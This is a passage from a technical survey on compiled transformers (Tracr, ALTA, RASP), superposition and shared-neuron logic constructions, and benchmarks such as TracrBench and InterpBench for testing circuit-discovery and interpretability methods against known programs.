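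A stricter limit concerns selectors that combine two tests. RASP allows both "select if A and B" and "select if A or B", but adding the two tests' QK matrices only implements "and". The sum gives a position a score of 2 if it passes both tests, 1 if it passes one and 0 if it passes neither. "And" works if the start marker scores 1.5. "Or" fails because, after multiplication by 100, a position that passes both tests gets $e^{100}$ times as much attention as a position that passes only one, when they should get equal attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of scores solves this in general if the two tests use separate variables.

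Tracr therefore doesn't accept combined selectors, apart from simple cases in which both tests use the same variables. The programmer can get around this by having an MLP merge two variables into one, but if each has ten values, the merged variable needs a field of 100 coordinates. Sometimes the programmer can avoid such a large field. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program uses an "or" to break ties between equal numbers, while the Tracr version prevents ties by adding a small multiple of each number's position to the number. With such changes, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper.

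### Loops and rules in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), a language and compiler from Google DeepMind, adds loops. The compiled network is a looped transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly and can stop when a chosen variable reaches a chosen value. It finishes looping before it produces any output, unlike the token-writing computers described earlier.

Their simplest example finds out whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Each position has a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a flag called done, which at first is on only at the leftmost position. Two heads copy both values from the left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the current position is not, the MLP flips the parity bit when the neighbour's parity is 1, and turns done on. For the input 1 0 1:

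| | Parity | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After one layer | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After two layers | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last parity bit is 0, so the number of 1s is even.

The compiler turns the MLP's job into if-then rules with one neuron each. One rule changes parity from 1 to 0 if the position is not done, its neighbour is done, and both parities are 1. The rule's neuron detects these four conditions as described earlier, with a constant of −3. Because values are one-hot, its outgoing weights are −1 for the old value and +1 for the new one. Of the program's seven rules, three update parity and done, and four erase what the heads delivered so that the next layer can deliver again.

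Rules save a lot of space in larger programs. When a function has several inputs, Tracr builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of their values. Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, but its MLP needs fewer than 2,000 neurons. The program solves every example in the dataset, although the longest take up to 512 layers.

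Arithmetic on one-hot values still takes many neurons. Shaw and colleagues' SUBLEQ interpreter needs only three layers per instruction, compared with nine in Giannou and colleagues' design. But with $N$ possible memory values, it needs on the order of $N^3$ neurons, or about 17 million for 8-bit numbers. The older design stores numbers in binary, so its neuron count grows only with the number of bits.

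### Why training misses a program that the network could run

Shaw and colleagues also used ALTA to study why trained transformers often fail at parity on inputs that differ from their training data. They trained on strings of up to 20 bits and tested on longer ones, up to 40 bits. In some runs, they gave the MLP much more supervision than usual by training it to reproduce every intermediate value of a known program, while the compiler supplied all the other weights. They did this for two versions of the left-to-right program, one using relative positions ("one to the left") and the other using absolute positions ("position 17"), and for a program that counts the 1s in one layer and then looks up whether the count is odd.

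| Training | Accuracy above 20 bits | Accuracy above 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the left-to-right program, relative positions | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of the left-to-right program, absolute positions | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the counting program | 78% | 50% |
| Inputs and answers only (best of eight models on long inputs) | 65% | 52% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Shaw and colleagues could work out the reason for the failures before training anything. They deleted every rule that the training inputs never trigger and every position that never occurs, then ran what was left. The counting program needs a separate rule for each count, and short strings never trigger the rule for 21. With absolute positions, nothing in the training data determines the vector for position 21. The relative version has only seven rules, and short strings trigger all of them.

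The models that saw only inputs and answers behaved like the counting program. Those with relative positions did fairly well on longer strings if the number of 1s had appeared in training, but all eight failed on strings with more 1s than that. Some had 40 layers with shared weights, enough for the left-to-right program, but they didn't learn it. The counting program needs 31 rules to handle its training data, more than four times as many as the left-to-right one, but only one layer. So in this task, gradient descent seems to have favoured few layers over few rules. Results on SCAN were similar, with models of up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers all generalising poorly.

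This is good evidence about which inputs the trained models fail on, but weaker evidence about how they work, because Shaw and colleagues compared answers, not internal values, and a quite different algorithm could fail on the same strings. They also prove that if the training data exercise every rule and condition, the compiled MLP is at a local optimum, meaning that slightly changing any single weight makes a regularised version of the loss worse. Training may still never reach those weights.

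### How many layers and heads does an algorithm need?

A compiled program, like the hand-built computers, gives only an upper limit on the size of transformer that a task needs. Weiss and colleagues tested how close this limit is to the true minimum by training transformers of the size that RASP predicts, and then smaller ones. Two-layer models reversed sequences with 99.9% accuracy, while one-layer models reached 23%, or 41% with twice as many heads and a wider stream.

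Sorting was different because one-layer models reached 99% accuracy, although the RASP program needs two layers. The models' attention was spread fairly evenly over the input, and Weiss and colleagues think they had found a shortcut. The alphabet had only 100 symbols, so a single head can measure how often each one occurs, which is enough to compute the symbol that belongs at each position. The RASP program used more layers than necessary because the programmer had written a general sorting algorithm, which this task did not require.

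Proving that a task needs a certain number of layers requires ruling out every shorter program. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) did this in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* for C-RASP, a variant of RASP that can combine positions only by counting them. They proved that C-RASP programs with counts nested $k$ deep can recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers with $k$ layers. The result applies to transformers that have no position vectors and round every number except the sums inside attention. Their test case is strings of alternating blocks, such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. Such a transformer with $k$ layers can recognise strings with exactly $k+2$ blocks, but not strings with exactly $k+3$.

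Trained models came close to this prediction. Six blocks should take four layers, and models with four layers reached 100% accuracy, while those with three reached 37%. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but models with ten layers reached only 62%, presumably because of difficulty in training rather than a limit of the architecture.

The number of layers also depends on the program's language. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives the extreme case of expressing a run of 1,000 a's. A logic that can express only that something happened earlier has to nest that statement 1,000 times, which compiles to 1,000 layers. C-RASP expresses the run as a single count, which takes one layer and matches experiments with trained models. A large layer count may therefore reflect the source language more than the task.

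Head counts are even less reliable. Tracr gives each selector its own head, while Weiss and colleagues' compiler merges averages that use the same selector in the same layer. Stream width is unreliable too. In the standard translation from C-RASP, it is about twice the number of subformulas in the program, but *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) points out that this is an upper limit and that overlapping directions might allow a narrower stream.

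### Traces of the compiler

Compiled weights are easy to recognise because most are zero and each variable has its own coordinates, orthogonal to the others. Tracr reserves these coordinates in every layer, even for a variable needed only once. In the fraction network, for example, the coordinate for the letter "b" is never needed. By contrast, Brösamle's hand-built network clears and reuses its registers, and ALTA's rules also overwrite variables.

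Most of this layout is unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the whole residual stream to make the variables harder to spot without changing the network's behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the right angles between variables to RASP's categorical values and hard attention. But the right angles can't be strictly required, since Lindner and colleagues compressed the fraction program from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

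The all-or-nothing attention comes from RASP, which cannot express that one position matters slightly more than another. A Tracr program also cannot raise the probability of one next word and lower that of another, as many components of real language models do. Other features reflect an older or simplified architecture. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists three things that Tracr relies on but modern language models often lack: constants in the MLPs, absolute position vectors, and a stream without normalisation.

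The order of the steps comes from the transformer, because a head can use only results that earlier layers have written. A RASP program that reverses a string must compute its length before moving any letters, and the trained reversal models in Weiss and colleagues' experiments followed the same order. In the model they examined, the second-layer head moved letters exactly as the program does. However, the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of averaging over all positions, so it seems to have computed the length differently.

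## What happens when registers must share dimensions?

Tracr gives every variable its own coordinates in every layer, and most of them are empty at any moment. In the fraction program, 11 of the 14 coordinates at the letter "a" start at zero.

A large language model probably has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite a study that found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and whose researchers suspected they had missed most of the model's features. By comparison, GPT-3's residual stream has room for only 12,288 directions at right angles to each other.

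The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and other researchers popularised in 2022, holds that trained networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, two features in one dimension. One feature pushes the coordinate up and the other pushes it down. If they are rarely active together, one ReLU for positive values and another for negative values can recover both features almost perfectly. A linear read-out, however, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

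The evidence from large models is indirect. Researchers usually find features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as ordinary ones on several common tests, so a long list of features doesn't prove that the model uses them all.

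### Three flags in two dimensions

Take three flags, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and give them directions 120° apart in a plane:

$$a=(1,\,0),\qquad b=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The stream holds the sum of the directions whose flags are on. A neuron reads a flag by taking the dot product of the stream with that flag's direction. Any two directions have a dot product of −½, so each active flag adds −½ to the other two read-outs.

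| Flags on | Stream | Read-outs for $a$, $b$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| $a$ | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ |
| $a$ and $b$ | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With at most two flags on, an active flag reads at least ½ and an inactive one at most 0. Any threshold in between separates them, and two neurons per flag restore the exact value from the read-out $r$:

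$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-\tfrac12)$$

This is 0 for $r\le0$ and 1 for $r\ge\tfrac12$. When all three flags are on, their directions cancel and the stream is the same as when all are off, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

In higher dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and the errors partly cancel. With $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.1 for 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions.

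### Compressing a compiled program

Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to study superposition in networks whose variables they already knew. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix $W$, shared by all layers, that compresses the stream from its original width $D$ to a smaller width $d$. Components write to the compressed stream through $W$ and read from it through $W^\top$, so each original coordinate becomes a direction in the smaller space, as in the three-flag example.

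The training objective has two parts with equal weight:

$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_{\text{layers } i}\big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

The first part of the loss compares the compressed model's output $\hat f_W$ with the original output $f$, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The second part compares the outputs of each layer, to encourage the compressed model to follow the same computation as the original. Training took 300,000 steps with 256 inputs per step, and other weightings of the two parts gave similar results.

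The fraction program kept its accuracy down to 6 of its 14 dimensions and got worse below that. Lindner and colleagues examined the learned directions at $d=8$:

| Variables | Result at $d=8$ |
|---|---|
| token "x", is_x, frac_prevs | mostly separate dimensions |
| tokens "a", "b", "c" | dropped |
| the position indices | overlapping directions |
| token "x" and is_x | partly shared space |

If a letter isn't "x", the program never needs to know which letter it is. The indices can overlap because only one is on at each position. Token "x" and is_x can share space because they carry practically the same information. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not sort the variables by usefulness in this way.

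The second program sorts a list of distinct numbers by working out each number's target position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models store the target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot field, whereas the compressed model seems to use a number along a single dimension.

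This happened even though the objective penalised such changes and every weight except $W$ was frozen. Correct outputs therefore don't guarantee that a compressed network still runs the program in its original form, so the compiler's labels can no longer be treated as exact ground truth. The experiment covers only two small programs and one compression method, so it provides little evidence of how often such changes occur.

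### Logic with shared neurons

In Tracr's compression, only the residual stream is shared, and each compiled neuron still has a separate function. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks in which the neurons are shared too. These networks compute the AND of every pair among $m$ flags, of which only a few are on. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 flags would need 499,500 neurons.

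Each neuron has a weight of 1 on each flag in a random selection and a constant of −1, so it fires when at least two of those flags are on. To read "A and B", the network averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both A and B.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given flag with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are then connected to both flags in any given pair. If flags A, B and C are on and all others are off, the average read-outs are as follows.

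| Pair | Why neurons fire | Average read-out |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | all fire; a tenth also receive C | 1.1 |
| A and D | only those that also receive B or C | 0.2 |
| D and E | only those that receive two or more of A, B and C | 0.03 |

A threshold of ½ gives the right answer in all three cases. Adding more flags would not change these averages, because flags that are off contribute nothing. It would only make it more likely that some pair has an unlucky set of neurons.

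Hänni and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ neurons. For a fixed error, the width therefore needs to grow only with a power of $\log m$. Their proof uses the eighth power, which gives about 5 million neurons for 1,000 flags, ignoring constant factors. That is ten times as many as one per pair. The proof guarantees fewer neurons than one per pair only for very large $m$, even though the averages in the example look good at 10,000 neurons.

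If the flags themselves are in superposition, the layer needs about $\sqrt m$ neurons, ignoring logarithms. Errors can grow exponentially over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each logic layer, much as Loom rounds its memory after every instruction. This works as long as $m$ is at most about $d^{1.5}$. A network with layers of 10,000 neurons could then simulate a logic circuit about a million gates wide, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of active flags.

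Adler and Shavit come closer to the limit. They assign each AND a small random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to those neurons. This computes $m'$ chosen ANDs without error using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. They also prove that no network can use far fewer. Specifying which pairs to combine takes about $m'\log m'$ bits, and an $n\times n$ weight matrix with a fixed number of bits per weight holds only about $n^2$. So $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, although they can store exponentially many.

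The random neurons in the example are the same whichever pairs are chosen, so they don't actually beat this limit. The read-out weights encode that choice, and each AND has its own output. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition as well. Their basic construction assumes that at most two inputs are on. Allowing $v$ active inputs introduces a factor of about $v2^v\log m$, and $v2^v$ is 10,240 for ten inputs.

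*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise constants for how wide a stored vector must be for separate threshold neurons to read every pairwise AND correctly. Each neuron adds the read-outs of two features, which gives about 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. But when few features are active, far more pairs have one active feature than two, so there are more chances for false alarms and a higher threshold works better. In the limit of extreme sparsity, the best threshold reduces the required width by a factor of four. With 100 active features out of a million, it reduces the width by only about a quarter, from about 27,500 dimensions to 20,600 according to the paper's leading-order formulas.

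It is less clear whether gradient descent finds such circuits. One test case is a 50-neuron network that must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues argued that networks trained on squared error mostly exploit a quirk of the task, a term that mixes the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they report that the network assigned each feature a sparse code over the neurons, much like the random codes of Hänni and colleagues. They call the match only suggestive because the theory concerns true-or-false features, while their network computes continuous ones.

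Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's internal vectors hardly affected its output. Error correction would have this effect, but they consider the experiments weak evidence that language models correct errors.

### Facts without a neuron each

A hand-written lookup table usually has one neuron per entry. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds much denser tables from gated MLPs, which are common in current language models. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies one dot product by a nonlinear function of another.

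In their simplest case, a key has +1 in coordinate $p$, −1 in coordinate $q$ and zeros elsewhere. Neuron $p$ computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_p)\,(A_p\cdot x)$$

where $A_p$ is its own row of weights. Only neuron $p$ has a positive first factor, so all others output 0. If $A_p$ has 0 in coordinate $p$ and $-h$ in coordinate $q$, the output is $h$. With 1,000 coordinates, 1,000 neurons can store a different number for each of 999,000 keys, and every neuron serves 999 of them. For more general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the first factors at random and find the remaining weights by solving linear equations.

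To store a fact such as "France → Paris", an MLP only has to output a vector that matches Paris better than any other answer. The MLP therefore computes a short code, and a random matrix expands it into an approximate answer. The code's length grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For $F$ facts with well-separated answers, this construction uses on the order of $F\log F$ parameters, the same growth rate as the theoretical minimum, but trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer parameters.

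Stored facts interfere with each other just as overlapping flags do. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, measure the margin by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one. For a similar construction with $m$ neurons, $d$ stream dimensions and randomly spread embeddings, they prove that it is at least

$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk from other facts. An MLP on its own needs only a positive margin. Inside a transformer, the margin has to be clearly above zero, because attention delivers each key mixed with traces of other tokens.

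Garcia and colleagues also edited facts by replacing the whole MLP of a one-layer transformer. With 10% of the facts changed, a new trained MLP scored 0.999 on a combined test of changed facts, unchanged facts and rephrased questions, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Scores with a hand-built MLP stayed above 0.98. But the sentences were synthetic statements about books and authors. Dugan and colleagues also had to remove the residual connections and fix several attention matrices before a transformer could use their MLPs reliably. These results therefore don't show that a fact-storing MLP could share a residual stream with other components.

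### Directions instead of coordinates

A variable can lose its own coordinate without superposition. If someone rotates a compiled network's residual stream, for example, the variables' directions stay at right angles and each value remains exactly readable. Shi and colleagues therefore use the term "superposition" only when the directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features.

When directions overlap, a component can still write a flag by adding the flag's direction and read it with a dot product. But each write also changes the values read for other flags, so reading needs a threshold, and too many active flags make the values unrecoverable. Overlapping directions therefore suit one-hot fields and flags for rare conditions better than binary registers. A random 64-bit number has about 32 bits set to 1, so its bits are not sparse. Hänni and colleagues say it is still open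 whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

Finding a readable direction also doesn't show that the network uses it as a variable. Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of any two sparse inputs can be read from a sufficiently wide MLP even when its weights are random. To show that a direction works as a register, a researcher has to change the value along it and check that the output changes accordingly.

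## Do interpretability tools recover programs that are already known?

Researchers usually test an explanation of a trained network by changing internal values and checking the output. Even an explanation that passes can't be checked against the true algorithm, because gradient descent leaves no record of it. Researchers usually compare the explanation with one that other people worked out by hand instead. One much-studied task is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes "Anna and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave the bill to" with "Anna". In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list the accepted explanation of how the model does this as 1,041 connections between components. They warn that the list probably includes connections that don't matter and misses some that do.

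A compiled network's source program determines what every component does, so researchers can check an interpretability tool's findings against it. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly for this purpose. They compare interpretability research without such networks to designing a microscope lens with no familiar object to test it on.

### Activation patching and circuit discovery

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces a component's output with the value it had on another input, and checks whether the answer changes. For example, Tracr's fraction program outputs 1, ½, ⅓, ½ for the input "x a c x". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output from a run on "a a c x" changes the answer to 0, 0, 0, ¼, which is the correct answer for "a a c x". The first MLP therefore carries all the information about the letters that the network uses. Patching the second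 MLP, which is idle, does not change the answer.

Some researchers replace the component's value with zero, or with its average over many inputs. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeats the main argument for using the value from another input instead, which is that the component then only takes values it could really produce.

Circuit discovery uses patching to find a small part of the network that is enough for a task. This part is called a circuit, in a broader sense than in "QK circuit". Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with all the connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the transmitted value with one from another input. If the output gets worse by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. GPT-2 Small has about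 32,000 connections at this level of detail. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

### ACDC on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on the Tracr networks for the fraction program (whose true circuit has 10 connections) and for a program that reverses a list (15 connections). They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, and with head importance scores, which rank components by their gradients.

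Every method has a setting that controls how much of the network it keeps. Varying this setting produces a curve of true connections found against false ones included, and the score is the area under that curve. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about ½, but scores can fall below ½ because Conmy and colleagues join the points on the curve pessimistically.

| Method | Fraction, patching from another input | Fraction, patching with zeros | Reversal, patching from another input | Reversal, patching with zeros |
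|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Head importance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it found both circuits perfectly at any threshold. Patching from another input reveals a component only if the component's value differs between the two inputs. Components that depend only on position, such as the head that computes the length of the list, have the same value for any two lists of equal length. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position vectors in the second run because ACDC otherwise missed all such components, but the scores still stayed low.

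Zeros were the worse choice on trained language models. When Conmy and colleagues switched to zeros, ACDC's score fell from 0.85 to 0.70 on the year task, from 0.87 to 0.54 on indirect objects, and from 0.98 to 0.91 on completing the documentation of Python functions. These scores measure agreement with hand-made circuits, so they are less certain than those for Tracr. They use KL divergence, the method's standard measure of change, which compares the full output distributions. Still, anyone who tuned ACDC on the two compiled programs would have picked the worse setting for all three language tasks.

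### TracrBench

Two programs are too few to rank methods reliably. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. Most use 3 to 10 RASP operations, the longest uses 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models could write the programs. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, solved only 57 of 101 test tasks in RASP, with 20 example programs in its prompt and five attempts at each task. It solved 96% of the tasks in Python. For the dataset itself, an earlier version of GPT-4-turbo got 49 programs right, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand. A program counted as correct only if both the RASP code and the compiled network agreed with a Python version on 1,000 inputs. Checking the network separately matters because Tracr mistranslates some programs,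 and the RASP code would then be an incorrect description of what the network computes.

### Are compiled weights too tidy?

The main objection to all these tests is that compiled networks are unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, that it has no superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its capacity. They argue that nobody can tune a circuit-finding method on such networks, and ACDC's results with zeros support this. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, makes the variables overlap but leaves idle components at exactly zero.

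Gupta and colleagues' solution is to train new networks to follow a known circuit. InterpBench contains 86 of these semi-synthetic networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are spare. Training pairs each component of the compiled network with one in the same layer of the new network and combines three penalties:

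| Penalty | Intervention | Output the new network should give |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | none | the correct answer |
| Interchange | patch a paired component in both networks | the patched compiled network's answer |
| Strictness | patch a spare component | the correct answer for the original input |

For the fraction program, patching the new network's first MLP as in the example above should give 0, 0, 0, ¼, while patching a spare head should leave the output at 1, ½, ⅓, ½. Gupta and colleagues found that spare components did part of the computation in networks trained with an older method, which lacked the strictness penalty. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed every patching test on a validation set, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

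The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. On 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The semi-synthetic networks behaved more like ordinary ones in this test than the Tracr networks did.

The answer key isn't perfect, however. When Gupta and colleagues patched spare components with zeros, some outputs changed. The strictness penalty only makes a spare component's contribution constant across the task's inputs, so removing that constant can still change the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers distrust patching with zeros.

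The 16 main networks revealed differences between methods that earlier tests could not. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing ($p\approx0.0004$), scoring higher in about 74% of random pairings of their results. It also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running it. A refined version that averages gradients between the original and replacement values did about as well as ACDC. But the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfection. This may have lowered the scores of subnetwork probing and the simpler attribution method, so the ranking may partly reflect how InterpBench trains its networks.

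### Does the usual score recognise the right circuit?

Without an answer key, researchers judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, meaning how well the network still does the task when they patch everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{network})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the output favours one answer over another, and "nothing" is the network with every component patched. A circuit that recovers the full effect scores 1. Mueller and colleagues use faithfulness for ordinary language models, but also trained an InterpBench-style network so that they could count correct connections directly.

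Known circuits can also show whether faithfulness is a reliable measure. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took circuits from ten InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks and replaced some of their connections without changing their size. They then compared pairs of circuits, counting as better the one that more often matched the full model's answers on unseen prompts (or, for the year task, more often gave a valid year). When faithfulness was measured with patches from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. With zeros instead of patches, the range was 8.4 to 70.2%. In one network, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one when zeros were used, and choosing it lowered agreement with the full model by an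 average of 61 percentage points.

Most errors with patches from other inputs were much smaller. The median loss on InterpBench was about half a percentage point, too small to mean much with 100 test prompts, though about a quarter of the errors led to losses of at least five points. The criterion for which circuit is better also depends on patching from other inputs, so it isn't independent of the method under test.

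Geng and colleagues' explanation is that patching everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to cope with the replacements. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent errors. In 96 of them, faithfulness then favoured the better circuit, and it did so on new prompts too. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so this success rate doesn't mean that restoring any particular signal would help.

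Choosing by faithfulness between circuits found by ACDC and three other methods gave the wrong answer in 18.0% of pairs for trained language models, compared with 8.7% for InterpBench. Both tests again used patches from other inputs. The tasks and circuits also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of realism alone.

### Can language models explain a circuit's parts?

Once we know which components matter, we still have to work out what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. The agents, which could run code on the networks, had to assign each component to one of five categories, describe its role and work out the circuit's overall task. In the fraction program, for example, the MLP that detects "x" is an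 "indicator" and the averaging head is an "aggregator". Khan and colleagues also tested three of the agents' language models on a three-number addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

| Model | Right category | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task | Llama components fully right, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 |
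| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

Always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The three stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. Either the planned experiment didn't test the whole claim or the code failed. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without errors.

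An agent can describe the task correctly without understanding the network, because it also sees examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did with the same model, but ran a patching-type experiment on only 15 of the tasks. On four of the 31, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

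### What a pass or a failure shows

Gemini had the best description score on the InterpBench circuits but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it treated signals that only correlated with the answer as causes. The Llama test covers only one circuit, but that circuit includes backup heads and components that look important but have little effect, which a small network trained for one task is unlikely to contain. Passing a test like InterpBench therefore shows that a tool can recover a certain kind of mechanism in a simple setting, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a larger model. InterpBench also isn't yet suited to testing some tools. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the benchmark's networks have too few features to put in superposition.

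Thurnherr and Scheurer consider failures more informative than successes. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that can't find the circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on large language models.

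This argument assumes that the known network is easier in every respect, which isn't always true. ACDC with patches from other inputs did badly on both compiled programs but much better on the language tasks. The small gradients in InterpBench could also cause a method to fail there even if it works on ordinary networks. A failure is strong evidence against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in a trained model. With a known program, researchers can see exactly which components the method missed, which helps them investigate the cause.

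### Translating weights back into code

Thurnherr also tried to skip circuit discovery by training a transformer to translate Tracr weights directly into RASP. Thurnherr trained it on about 550,000 randomly generated programs, each paired with its compiled weights. The transformer took each weight matrix as one input token, labelled with its type and place in the network, and generated the program one token at a time, with four tokens to a line.

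Thurnherr's main measure of success was an exact match with the original program. The translator produced one in 31% of cases when Thurnherr supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, and in 26% when it had to continue from its own. In that harder setting, 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original. Many of the differences were harmless, such as independent lines in a different order, or the absolute value in place of a ReLU for numbers that are never negative. But computing the same function is a weaker standard than recovering the algorithm. Some of the random programs were trivial and returned nothing for any input, although the translator recovered more complex ones too.

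The translator relied on patterns that trained weights don't have. A compiled matrix is mostly zeros, with its nonzero entries in clear lines or triangles, as in the triangular attention matrix of the fraction program. Retraining the translator on realistic weights would require many trained networks with known programs. At InterpBench's one to eight hours per network, 550,000 of them would take between 60 and 500 years on a single graphics processor. The translator was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could translate. Its training programs were random combinations of operations, which, as Thurnherr and Scheurer note, often don't correspond to realistic algorithms. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) needs no such training data, because it rewrites the trained network as a program and then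 simplifies that program.

### Do two networks run the same algorithm?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses known programs to test a method that compares networks without interpreting them. For each of two networks, the method makes variants that should run the same algorithm, usually by altering components outside the circuit. It then checks whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of vectors into the other. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant is always closer and near 1 if it is closer only about half the time, which means the two networks are hard to tell apart.

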